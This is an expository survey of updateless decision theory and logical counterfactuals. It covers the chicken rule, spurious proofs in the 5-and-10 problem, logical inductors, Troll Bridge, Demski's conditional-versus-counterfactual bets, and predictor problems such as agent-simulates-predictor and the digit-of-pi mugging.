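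The third step of the algorithm assumes that the agent can always tell which of two utilities is higher. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a post from January 2012, argues that the agent can do this for whole numbers and fractions but not for real numbers in general.

The second step can fail too, because an action may have no provable payoff. One commenter suggested assigning such actions a payoff of zero, as long as some other action has a provable positive payoff. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a procedure but was reluctant to call the result optimal, since an action with no provable payoff might still be the best one.

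### Telling serious conditionals from silly ones

The chicken rule keeps spurious conditionals out of the agent's calculation but does not define what makes them spurious. Slepnev called them "silly", as opposed to the "serious" conditionals that a decision should depend on, and considered the lack of a precise distinction a bigger problem than the choice of a length limit. Readers proposed several ways to make the distinction precise.

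Under one proposal, a conditional is silly if the formal system has a shorter proof that its first half is false, or that its second half is true, than of the conditional itself. "Action 2 implies 0" would be silly if the easiest way to prove it is to prove first that the agent doesn't take action 2. Slepnev replied that he could alter the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and so trap an agent that uses this criterion with arguments based on Löb's theorem. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on the exact order in which the agent lists proofs. The world with a long computation in one branch shows that even an unaltered system can have short spurious proofs.

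Under another proposal, a conditional is serious if it has a proof that doesn't use the agent's code, as in Lemma 1. The reader who suggested it doubted that every serious conditional would qualify. Slepnev objected that the world program isn't already divided into the agent and everything else, so the agent has to find its own copies. For example, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs agent2(), the agent must examine its own code to prove that the two programs give the same output. The criterion would exclude that proof, which gives the agent its reason to take one box.

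A related suggestion was to rank the agent's beliefs. To evaluate an action, the agent would first suppose that it takes the action, then add its other beliefs in order, discarding any that led to a contradiction. The world program apart from the agent would come early in the order and the agent's own source code last. Slepnev thought the idea was new, but the hard part was again specifying "the world program apart from the agent".

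Others proposed giving every agent a slight chance of erring and acting at random. No action would then have probability zero, so the agent could compare payoffs conditional on each action. Slepnev objected that the copies of the agent would have to make the same errors at the same time.

To see why, suppose that in Newcomb's problem the acting copy and the predictor's copy each independently make the wrong choice with probability 0.001.

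| What the agent normally does | Expected payoff given one box | Expected payoff given both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Takes one box | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the agent normally takes both boxes, a copy that takes one has made an error. The predictor's copy probably has not made one, so the opaque box is probably empty. If the agent normally takes one box, a copy that takes both still finds the million in the opaque box. Either way, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent reasons like a causal decision theorist.

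If both copies share one source of error, the box is full whenever the agent takes one box, and one-boxing wins. But whoever sets up the shared source has to mark both copies in the world program, which gives the agent the information it was supposed to discover. One reader answered that the errors need only exist in the agent's calculations, where we can define them however we like, but we would still have to know which parts of the world count as copies.

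Errors can also lead an agent to assign the wrong consequences to an action. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an agent that takes the best action only if cosmic rays have hit it. Given that it takes that action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so the best action looks worse than it is. Demski and Garrabrant add that uncertainty doesn't always block spurious proofs. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still go through the usual argument for the case where it does.

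### Where the definition applies

Despite these difficulties, Slepnev and Nesov precisely defined the best action for a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. An action is optimal relative to F if F proves a payoff for every action and the payoff for this action is the highest. An agent that follows the chicken rule takes the optimal action if F is sound. This approach improves on examples with a hand-written module because the same code handles both Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents.

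Slepnev limited the claim to "fair" problems, where the relevant conditionals have easy proofs. He had no good account of even slightly unfair ones, which include games between agents with different code or different payoffs. They also include problems where a predictor itself searches for proofs about the agent, since, as Soares and Fallenstein note, Peano arithmetic may be too weak to prove what each action leads to. And if world() has access to the agent's source code, it can give any particular program a low payoff, so no agent does well in every world.

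The definition is also far from usable. Listing every string of 100 symbols from an alphabet of 20 would produce about 10^130 candidates, and a formal proof about even a short program could easily be longer than 100 symbols. When a reader observed that the 2010 agent could not solve its own version of Newcomb's problem in practice, Slepnev agreed that it was completely impractical. He suggested that a more realistic agent might check proofs from elsewhere, such as books on game theory. His later example with Q shows that such an agent would also need to know how its source had selected the proofs.

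### Weighting conditionals by proof length

A proof-based agent also can't weigh uncertain outcomes, because a theorem gives a single payoff and no probabilities. If the agent can't prove what an action leads to, it has no estimate for that action.

A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post tried to fill this gap by letting the agent add unproved assumptions. The agent would look for theorems of the form "if X is true and agent() = a, then world() = u" and average the payoffs u, giving more weight to theorems with a shorter X. Slepnev pointed out that X could be a contradiction, in which case the theorem would hold for any payoff and the weighted average would be meaningless. The commenter hoped for a workaround, and another commenter suggested logics in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything, but nobody worked out a version.

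*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which records ideas from September 2013 by its author and the researcher Paul Christiano, instead assigns weight to the proofs themselves. People tend to trust a conditional more if its proof doesn't involve simulating the agent, and such a proof is often shorter. The method therefore generates random proofs in Peano arithmetic, with shorter ones more likely, and discards invalid ones. The probability of payoff u given action a is the share of the remaining proofs of "agent() = a implies world() = (some number)" in which the number is u.

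For each action, these probabilities add up to 1, as McAllister required of the module. If the formal system is consistent, the true payoff of the action the agent takes has probability 1. An agent can estimate the probabilities as closely as it likes from a finite sample of proofs, so it doesn't need an oracle. The method also works with an inconsistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic plus a false claim about the billionth digit of pi. Such a theory could represent the beliefs of someone who hasn't computed the digit.

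But the probabilities for the other actions depend on how long the proofs are. Suppose each additional symbol makes a proof half as likely, and only two proofs about action 2 are relevant in the 5-and-10 problem. A 30-symbol proof that follows from the world's code gives a payoff of 10, and a spurious 40-symbol proof gives 0. The first is 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely, so action 2 has an expected payoff of about 9.99, and the agent takes it and gets 10. This contradicts the spurious theorem, so a sound system can't contain such a proof for this agent.

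Adding a computation to world() that lengthens the first proof to 50 symbols and leaves the other at 40 reverses the odds. The expected payoff of action 2 falls to about 0.01, although its actual payoff is still 10 and only the difficulty of proving it has changed. The agent takes action 1 for a payoff of 5, which makes the spurious theorem true.

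## Conditioning logical probabilities on the agent's action

The proof-length method judges an action by how hard its consequences are to prove. A more natural candidate for the module is a single probability distribution P over all the sentences of a logical language. Some of these sentences describe what S returns and others describe how the world programs run, so the module can use ordinary conditional probability:

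M(X, Y, E) = P(E and "S returns Y on X") ÷ P("S returns Y on X")

As long as the denominator isn't zero, a coherent distribution gives values that add up to 1 for each output, as McAllister required. It can also capture logical ties that a simulator misses. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a separate program, S′, and the agent has good but inconclusive evidence that S and S′ always agree. The agent assigns probability 0.495 to both returning "one box", 0.495 to both returning "two boxes", and 0.005 to each way of disagreeing. Then p1 is 0.495 ÷ 0.5 = 0.99 and p2 is 0.005 ÷ 0.5 = 0.01. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the agent takes one box, even though it has no proof about S′ and nobody has marked S′ as a copy.

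Soares reported, from memory, that Dai prefers this approach to the causal graphs of functional decision theory. But Dai doesn't consider the matter settled. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he lists seven problems he was working on, or hoping others would solve, before he mostly left decision theory. One is how humans, who can't read their own source code, should reason about logical correlations between their choices and other people's. Another is how to define logical conditionals and counterfactuals, and whether the definitions lead to reasonable decisions. He knew of no definitive solution to any of them and was unsure whether UDT was on the right track.

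### A market in mathematical claims

Conditioning requires a distribution that handles logical uncertainty sensibly. *Logical Induction* describes an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that produces such a distribution and works like a betting market.

Each day the market posts a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every logical sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 0.3. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems. Traders are programs that read the prices so far and place orders. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

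A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are not. To measure gains and losses, we value the trader's shares under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems still allow. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader can lose only what it spends before the theorem appears on the list, and it gains 50 cents every day after that.

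Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. A trader might buy ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. If the prover then publishes a theorem that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody finds out which one is true.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. The paper's main theorem is that a computable algorithm can meet this criterion for any theorem prover of this kind. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader, and each day it searches for prices at which that trader has almost nothing to gain.

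Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change continuously as prices change. If a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would be stable. But a trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

The criterion implies that the price of each sentence converges over time and that the final prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and contradictions at $0. Prices also reflect patterns before the prover confirms them. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long its proof is. If no efficient method can predict the digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.

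These guarantees apply in the long run. The algorithm is extremely slow, and no computable formula bounds how long the prices take to become accurate. It also doesn't choose which questions to work on, so it can't make decisions by itself.

The paper calls its performance on counterpossible questions "interesting but unclear", and illustrates the difficulty with Fermat's last theorem. A mathematician who was asked in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false would have mentioned elliptic curves that lack a property called modularity. Now that the theorem has been proved, classical logic also allows the answer that 1 = 2, but the earlier answer still seems better. An agent that conditions on its own action faces the same difficulty, because it may lose the useful answer when it works out what it will do.

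"Logical Induction" proves that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a new axiom gives a logical inductor for the theory with that axiom added. This doesn't help once the prover has refuted the axiom. No assignment of truth values then fits both the theorems and the axiom, so a trader's shares can't be valued and no trader can count as exploiting the market. Any conditional prices from that day on therefore satisfy the logical induction criterion.

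### Dividing by almost nothing

The trouble starts before the probability of an action reaches zero. In the 5-and-10 problem, action 1 pays 5 and action 2 pays 10. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.000001 to taking action 2, and divides that probability between a payoff of 10 and a payoff of 0:

| P(action 2 and payoff 10) | P(action 2 and payoff 0) | Expected payoff given action 2 | Agent takes |
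|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000009 | 0.0000001 | 9 | action 2 |
| 0.0000006 | 0.0000004 | 6 | action 2 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.0000009 | 1 | action 1 |

The first and last rows differ by less than a millionth in each probability, but they lead to opposite decisions. In the first row the agent takes action 2, receives 10, and can correct its estimate. In the last row it takes action 1, so it doesn't test its low estimate for action 2, as with the truthful but misleading module.

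Traders may have too little to gain from correcting the last row. Suppose the agent faces a fresh copy of the problem every day and always takes action 1, but each day the prover has not yet proved which action the agent will take. The price of "the agent takes action 2 today" is 50 cents on the first day and halves each day after that. A trader that sold one share a day of the overpriced "action 2 today, and payoff 0" would never take in more than $1 in total. If it sold more and more shares, its possible losses would be unlimited, because the agent might still take action 2. A trader that bought "action 2 today, and payoff 10" would never collect anything.

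The prover can correct the estimate if it publishes "action 2 implies 10" early enough. Anyone can then sell shares in "action 2 and payoff 0" without risk, so their price collapses. Because the agent gets no experience of actions it never takes, the conditional estimates for those actions depend on which proofs the market finds in time.

The agent can avoid division by zero by using a probabilistic form of the chicken rule, in which it immediately takes any action that has probability zero. The rule doesn't apply to an action with probability 0.000001, so it doesn't change any row of the table.

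### Forced exploration

A common remedy is to make the agent act at random now and then. Suppose it explores on 1% of days by tossing a coin to choose between the two actions, so the probability of action 2 is at least 0.005. If the market gives a 90% chance that action 2 pays 0, it prices "action 2 today, and payoff 0" at 0.0045 or more. A trader that sells one share a day now earns at least $45 over 10,000 days, and its income has no upper limit. The trader will exploit the market unless the market corrects the price.

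Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents exploration as an extension of the chicken rule. A broader form of the rule makes the agent take any action whose probability is below a small threshold, so it does something unexpected whenever it becomes too confident about its behaviour. Exploration has a similar effect but uses an outside source of randomness.

Exploration is dangerous when some actions are disastrous. An exploring agent with a button that destroys the world would eventually press it. If it explores on 1% of days and presses the button on half of those days, its chance of pressing it within 1,000 days is over 99%.

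The results can also be unrepresentative. Someone who skips work on one random day a year learns what a single absence leads to, but not what would happen if they decided to stop turning up. UDT needs the second kind of answer because it evaluates the agent's choice together with everything logically tied to it. In Newcomb's problem, an exploratory choice breaks that tie if the predictor foresees the agent's normal choice but not its coin tosses. Exploration then shows that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, for the same reason as in the case of independent errors discussed earlier.

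A predictor can also respond to whether the agent is exploring. For example, action 2 in the 5-and-10 problem could pay 10 when the agent chooses it deliberately and 0 when a coin toss selects it. An agent that starts out preferring action 1 would try action 2 only by coin toss, so its records would accurately show that action 2 had always paid 0. Based on those records, it would keep preferring action 1 and miss a payoff of 10 every day.

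An agent that merely averages its past payoffs can escape this trap if it starts with a high enough estimate for action 2. It then chooses action 2 deliberately, gets 10 and keeps choosing it. Demski's problem is more severe because the agent's starting beliefs make no difference.

### The bridge and the troll

An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as a flaw in its logic, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10. Demski credits the results to the researcher Sam Eisenstat.

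The simplest version uses a proof-based agent that crosses if Peano arithmetic proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise wades. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Few mathematicians doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge appears safe. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves B, and suppose the agent crosses.
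2. The agent's code lets it cross only after a proof that crossing yields 10. Peano arithmetic has therefore proved two different payoffs for crossing, which means it can prove that the agent doesn't cross.
3. Peano arithmetic can also follow the successful proof search step by step and prove that the agent does cross. It is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
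5. So if B is provable, B is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves B.

The agent wades instead of crossing the bridge. Demski accepts that decision, since the bridge is safe only if the agent's logic is consistent, and the agent can't prove that. He objects that the agent is certain the bridge would explode when it should be unsure, and that it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

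*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, an earlier presentation with slightly different payoffs, locates the mistake in step 2, where the argument infers from the agent's action that a successful proof search must have caused it. The inference is logically sound, but working out what an action would lead to requires reasoning from the action to its effects.

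The counterexample also undermines the idea that shorter proofs indicate better counterfactuals. If the agent searches only proofs of up to n symbols, the length of the proof that crossing goes badly grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that crossing yields 10 must be longer than n, because the agent would otherwise have found it and crossed. A module that gives the most weight to short proofs would therefore predict the explosion.

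### A conditioning agent at the bridge

The second version of the problem is aimed at agents that weigh risks. This agent's distribution P gives probability 1 to everything its formal system can prove and 0 to everything the system can refute. It follows three rules in order:

1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(wade) = 0, wade.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff conditional on taking it, and wade if there is a tie.

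The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of rule 1, so an agent that crosses because it expects to do well gets 10.

Suppose the formal system proves B and the agent crosses. Since P gives B probability 1, the expected payoff given crossing is −10 whenever P(cross) is above zero. Wading is worth 0, so rule 3 would have made the agent wade. The agent must therefore have crossed because of rule 1, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. So B is true if it is provable. The system can reproduce this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves B.

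The agent now expects −10 from crossing and wades. If we judged the chance of a flaw in its logic to be one in a million, crossing would seem to be worth 0.999999 × 10 − 0.000001 × 10 = 9.99998. The agent would wade even if the explosion's payoff were −0.000001 instead of −10, because the same proof would still work. It would then give up a payoff of 10 to avoid a loss of 0.000001.

The agent's arithmetic is correct. If P(cross) is 0.001, then the probability that the agent crosses and the bridge explodes is also 0.001, so the probability of an explosion given crossing is 1. In the 5-and-10 table, the conditional estimate could take almost any value because its denominator was tiny. Here a proof determines the estimate, so the agent refuses to cross a safe bridge.

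Demski compares this with the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In that problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. An agent that conditions on smoking takes it as a sign of the lesion and abstains. The agent at the bridge similarly takes crossing as a sign that its logic has failed.

One reader thought the reasoning at the bridge was sane. The reader argued that an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent, so it had better not cross. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player has to work out where a move leads before calling it insane. If the player instead begins by thinking "only a lunatic would play this, so I would play the rest of the game badly", the move looks bad only because the player has already rejected it.

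Another reader pointed out that the argument about the proof-based agent depends on what that agent does when it finds no suitable proof. If it crossed by default, step 2 of the first argument would fail, because the agent could cross without proving that crossing yields 10. Demski replied that the troll's behaviour can change to match the new agent, so that the troll still blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses for a bad reason. The agent then concludes again that crossing would cause an explosion.

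Random exploration doesn't solve the conditioning agent's problem, because a coin toss is also a bad reason to cross. If the troll punishes exploratory crossings, a proof that crossing is bad implies that the agent crosses only when it explores or when its logic has failed. The bridge explodes in both cases, so Löb's theorem applies as before.

Demski says the argument extends to an agent that uses a logical inductor and explores. Such an agent might keep crossing for a long time, collecting 10 on each trip, and stop when it finds the proof. He omits the derivation, so this case is less secure than the others. One sceptic suggested checking what happens if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth trades to get the agent to cross.

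Demski uses the example to test definitions of "what would happen if", and doesn't claim that problems of this kind are common. Conditioning with a chicken rule fails the test, but dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem, which he considers much more common. He also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that agents will have to accept the weakness.

### Bets on what the agent would get

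By 2021 Demski thought this problem could be solved. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional expectations, but that the agent shouldn't calculate the counterfactual expectations from the conditional ones.

He wants them to be equal because otherwise the agent is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. As a simplified example, suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem assigns a 99% probability to the opaque box being full, conditional on taking one box. Its counterfactual probability is only 50%, because it thinks its choice can't affect the contents.

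Before the choice, a bookmaker offers the agent a ticket for $98. The ticket pays $100 if the agent takes one box and the box is full, and the bookmaker refunds the price if the agent takes both boxes. The agent values the ticket at $99, so it buys. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $51 as part of the act of taking one box. The agent now uses its counterfactual probability and values the ticket at $50, so it regards the sale as a gain. If it takes one box on these terms, it loses $47 whatever the box contains. If it takes both, it gets its $98 back and breaks even on the bets.

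An agent that calculated its counterfactual expectations directly from its conditional ones would avoid losing to the bookmaker, but it would refuse to cross the bridge. Demski's alternative starts with an agent whose conditional and counterfactual expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for wading. The agent acts only on the counterfactual expectations and has no chicken rule.

Suppose the agent's formal system proved B. The conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but the counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. The agent would still cross, and for a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone and the payoff would be 10. A proof of B would therefore not make B true, so Löb's theorem no longer yields a proof of B. Without such a proof, the conditional expectation can stay at 10 too. The two expectations would differ only in a situation that never arises,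 so the bookmaker could not exploit the difference.

One could design a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't decide by conditional expectations, and agents that do decide that way don't cross. Nobody could cross safely, so refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

### What the proposal lacks

In the example, the two expectations match by assumption. Demski wants rules that would lead an agent to learn matching expectations from experience, but he says he has not constructed them.

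He takes probability theory as his model. Its axioms leave open how likely rain is but require the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1. A theory of counterfactuals could similarly leave most judgements to the agent and impose a few consistency rules. The weakest rule he considers is that if the agent takes an action, what it would get from that action must match what it does get. Eisenstat favoured a theory along these lines for a time but, according to Demski, came to accept the Dutch book argument.

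Demski tests the weak rule on a repeated version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where the small box holds $1 and the big box holds $10 or nothing. A trader in the agent's market might hold the physical hypothesis, that the contents don't depend on the choice, or the logical hypothesis, that they do. If the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, the hypotheses give these values:

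| Hypothesis | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 5 | 6 |
| Logical | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the agent takes one box and gets $10. The logical hypothesis was right about the chosen action, and the physical one was $5 too low. The agent then has to settle bets about what it would have got by taking both boxes. If most of the market's wealth is behind the physical hypothesis, the price moves to $11 because the big box was full. Traders who bet on $1 lose their money, although nobody observes what the other choice would have yielded. Demski suspects that the physical hypothesis can dominate forever in this way, but he lists this as a claim still to check.

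Eisenstat at one point defended the resulting belief as reasonable for an agent that suspects the predictor fills the box only when the agent takes one box as an experiment, since no experiment could refute that suspicion.

Refunding bets on untaken actions would give the logical hypothesis an advantage. If the agent took one box, only the bets conditional on taking one box would count, and the traders who expected $10 would profit from those who expected $5. If the agent took both boxes and got $1, the logical hypothesis would gain again.

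The usual formula for conditional probability already provides refundable bets, but it also makes their prices depend on proofs. A proof that crossing implies an explosion drives the price of "cross and no explosion" to zero, so the agent wades instead of crossing. Demski therefore wants a more basic kind of conditional bet, whose price doesn't have to change in response to such a proof. If crossing has always gone well, the price of a bet on no explosion, conditional on crossing, could then stay high.

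This departs from probability theory more than it may appear to. Some philosophers already reject the ratio as the definition of conditional probability, because it is undefined when the condition has probability zero. As far as Demski knows, they still accept it whenever the denominator is positive. He would let conditional probability differ from the ratio even then. He also expects that this version would still need a chicken rule, since refunds leave no information about an action the agent never takes. He thinks the rule could be harmless here, because the agent can cross based on the new bets instead.

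He also does not want to force exploration, because the agent might then press the world-destroying button. His agent would experiment only when it expected the information to be worth the risk. To show that such an agent learns enough, he would need to assume that it faces no traps (actions that do irreparable harm), or at least that it believes it faces none.

Even a complete version would not provide the module UDT needs. Demski states that none of these proposals handles counterfactual mugging, which he treats as a separate problem to tackle once the theory of counterfactuals is in place.

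More recent work has not closed the gap. A framework presented at a 2025 conference at Carnegie Mellon University describes several decision theories in the same formal terms. For functional decision theory, it takes as given a mapping from each policy to a distribution over what happens under that policy, which is the same mapping that UDT1.1 needs from its module.

Demski has since defended UDT with a requirement he calls calibration: when we judge how well an agent does on a problem, we should give it beliefs that match what happens when agents of its kind face that problem. But a calibrated agent that always makes the same choice gives every other choice probability zero, so its conditional expectations for those choices are undefined. Demski acknowledges this and says there are several possible repairs, but he doesn't settle on one. He also considers it a drawback of UDT that someone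 has to supply the agent's prior, and he asks which mathematical truths that prior should already contain.

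## How long the module should think

A prior contains a mathematical truth only if someone has done the computing, so a designer has to decide how much computing the module should do before the agent acts on its answers. More computing can help, because the guarantees for logical inductors apply only in the long run, and an agent that stops searching for proofs too early can miss the one it needs.

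In an ordinary bet, extra computing takes time but does no other harm. Suppose you win $10 for correctly guessing whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even. A blind guess is worth $5 on average, and a guess after computing the digit is worth $10. In general, an agent that learns a fact before choosing can do at least as well as one that doesn't, because it can ignore the fact and choose as it would have anyway. But this argument assumes that nothing else depends on how the agent would react to the fact, and that assumption fails when there is a predictor.

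### A predictor that the agent can simulate

Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", which Slepnev posted on LessWrong in 2011. The predictor has much less computing power than the agent. It can't run the agent's code to the end, but it can reason about that code in general terms. The agent can run the predictor's code, so it can learn the prediction before choosing.

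If it does this, the agent treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes for the extra $1,000, whether the opaque box is full or empty. The predictor can therefore foresee the choice without knowing how the simulation comes out. It leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

Now suppose the agent stops before running the simulation and reasons only that the predictor is reliable. Its module gives a probability close to 1 that the box is full if the agent takes one box (p1), and close to 0 if the agent takes both (p2), so the agent takes one box. The predictor can follow this short argument too, so it fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000.

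The simulation sets both p1 and p2 to zero. The agent takes one box only if p1 exceeds p2 by more than 0.001, so learning a true mathematical fact removes its reason to do so.

The predictor in Slepnev's problem is right, because it predicts two boxes and the agent takes two. One reader of Slepnev's post still complained that the problem contradicts itself, since the predictor foresees the choice and yet behaves the same whatever the agent chooses. Another reader argued that this is a different kind of problem from Newcomb's, because the predictor can follow high-level reasoning but not a simulation, so the payoff depends on how the agent thinks as well as on what it does. That description is fair, but the agent would still be $999,000 richer if it had decided by the short argument.

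### The problem in terms of proofs

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post by orthonormal, revised in 2015, makes the problem precise for proof-based agents. It uses Peano arithmetic and standard set theory, a stronger formal system that can prove Peano arithmetic is sound. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and fills the box only if it finds a proof of one-boxing. The agent checks the best outcomes first, starting with a payoff of $1,001,000.

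| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| all proofs in Peano arithmetic | set-theory proofs up to length N | both boxes | $1,000 |
| set-theory proofs up to length N | all proofs in Peano arithmetic | one box | $1,000,000 |

In the first row, the predictor's search is finite, so a step-by-step proof in Peano arithmetic can establish its outcome. If the predictor fills the box, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If the predictor leaves it empty, the best provable payoff is $1,000, again from taking both boxes. The predictor finds a short proof in set theory that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so it leaves the box empty.

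In the second row, the agent can't trace the predictor's longer search. But set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, which gives a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box. Peano arithmetic can trace the agent's finite search, so the predictor finds its proof and fills the box.

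The two rows differ in the agent's axioms as well as its computing power, so they don't isolate the effect of computing power. The agent in the first row can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. A commenter on the post granted that this might justify taking both boxes, but was still worried that the agent proves that one-boxing pays nothing and doesn't prove that it pays $1,000,000.

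The same weakness appears when the other player is a person. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a game from Slepnev in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. If it treats the human's number as fixed, its best reply to 9 is 1, so a human who knows how the agent reasons can write 9 and leave it with 1, without having to simulate it. An agent that couldn't see the human's number might have been able to hold out for 5.

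### A coin that is a digit of pi

In Drescher's problem, the agent could decline to compute the prediction. It is harder to say what the agent should do if it already knows the mathematical fact. Suppose Omega runs the counterfactual mugging with the trillionth decimal digit of pi in place of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid if the digit had been even. You compute the digit and find that it is even.

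Let q be the module's probability that the digit is odd, and suppose that Omega's predictions are always right. Compared with refusing, paying is worth

10,000 × q − 100 × (1 − q)

This is positive when q is above about 0.0099. Before the computation, q is 0.5 and paying is worth $4,950. Afterwards q is zero and paying costs $100.

In the ordinary mugging, the factors of one half are fixed weights in the utility function, but with the digit of pi, the factor of one half comes from the module. A program that computes the digit has only one actual history, and the module assigns the other history a positive probability only until it has computed the digit. So a UDT agent can keep all its weights fixed and still stop paying once its module has finished the computation. To go on paying, the agent must also be updateless about logical facts, which means acting on the uncertainty it had before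 the computation.

The case for paying is the same as for an ordinary coin. An agent that expects such offers and hasn't computed the digit would commit to pay. If it knew it would refuse later, it would want to bind its later self or avoid learning the digit. An agent that refuses after computing the digit would also do worse in these problems as its computing power grew.

The argument against paying is that an odd digit was never possible, so you would give up $100 for a payment that the definition of pi rules out. The argument for paying also seems to apply to cases where paying would be a mistake. If Omega used the third digit of pi, which is 4, keeping the money would seem sensible, and it is hard to say how far along the expansion that stops being true.

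A more technical objection is that if the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what you would do if it were even, and it is unclear what Omega should simulate. Suppose your beliefs come from a logical inductor whose traders compute pi by many methods. Omega alters every computation of pi it recognises so that the digit comes out even. If your richest traders use a method Omega doesn't recognise, the simulated version of you still believes the digit is odd, so it can tell that it is in a simulation, and it pays to win the real prize. If Omega recognises the method, the simulated version believes the digit is even and refuses. Omega would then reward one agent and not the other because of how they compute pi, which makes the problem look unfair.

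A commenter answered this objection with a version in which Omega only makes a forecast and doesn't simulate anything impossible. While nobody can yet learn anything about the digit, Omega estimates the probability that you will pay $1 later if the digit turns out to be odd. Later, everyone can compute the digit. If it is even, Omega pays you $10 with the probability it estimated. If it is odd, you can choose to pay $1. Someone Omega expects to pay averages 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, and someone it expects to refuse gets nothing. The best policy is still to pay after learning that the digit is odd.

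Another reader thought the decision should depend on whether you trust Omega not to have computed the digit beforehand and whether you believe it would really have paid, not on how difficult the computation is. An Omega that knew the digits could pick an even one every time and collect $100 from everyone with a policy of paying.

Suppose you give probability t to an honest Omega, which picked the digit without knowing whether it was odd or even, and probability 1 − t to this trick. Before you compute the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of 4,950 × t − 100 × (1 − t), which is positive when t is above about 0.02. So with these payoffs, distrust justifies refusing only if it is almost complete. Someone who trusts Omega completely still has to choose whether to act on the belief they held before the computation or the one they hold now.

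### Too early or too late

Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) describes the conflict as one within UDT itself, because thinking longer is a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. A module that runs for a long time computes the prediction in Drescher's problem and the digit in the mugging, so it has in effect updated on logic. A module that stops early hasn't computed these facts, but it also lacks much of the other information the agent needs. Logical induction gives essentially no guarantees about the quality of beliefs after a short time, so a module that stops early could be badly wrong about the results of any policy.

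An agent can't avoid the choice by treating the results of computations like observations and planning a reaction to each in advance, as UDT1.1 does for every input. The 2024 series that began with *UDT1.01* explains why. It distinguishes plannable observations, for which the agent can prepare a response, from unplanned ones, for which it can't or didn't. To choose a policy, the agent has to estimate quantities such as how strongly its choice in wartime affects the chance of war, and it reacts to those estimates without having planned how. If it adds them to the policy as further inputs, it has many more policies to compare and needs new estimates to compare them.

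### Choosing a policy early

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) uses a logical inductor in two stages. The agent first runs the inductor for a short time and uses its prices to choose a policy, which is a program that reads the prices from a much longer run and returns an action. The agent can therefore use everything it learns later, but its early beliefs determine how it uses that knowledge. If the long run takes n days, the short run takes f(n) days, where f grows more slowly than n.

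With a logical coin, the agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard to compute in the early stage. In Drescher's problem, the predictor also runs a logical inductor, for longer than the agent's early stage but not as long as the agent's long run. The predictor can then reproduce the computation that selects the policy and respond to the result. In the early stage, the agent doesn't yet know the prediction, so it can see that a policy of one-boxing leads to a full box. It follows that policy even after it learns what the predictor did.

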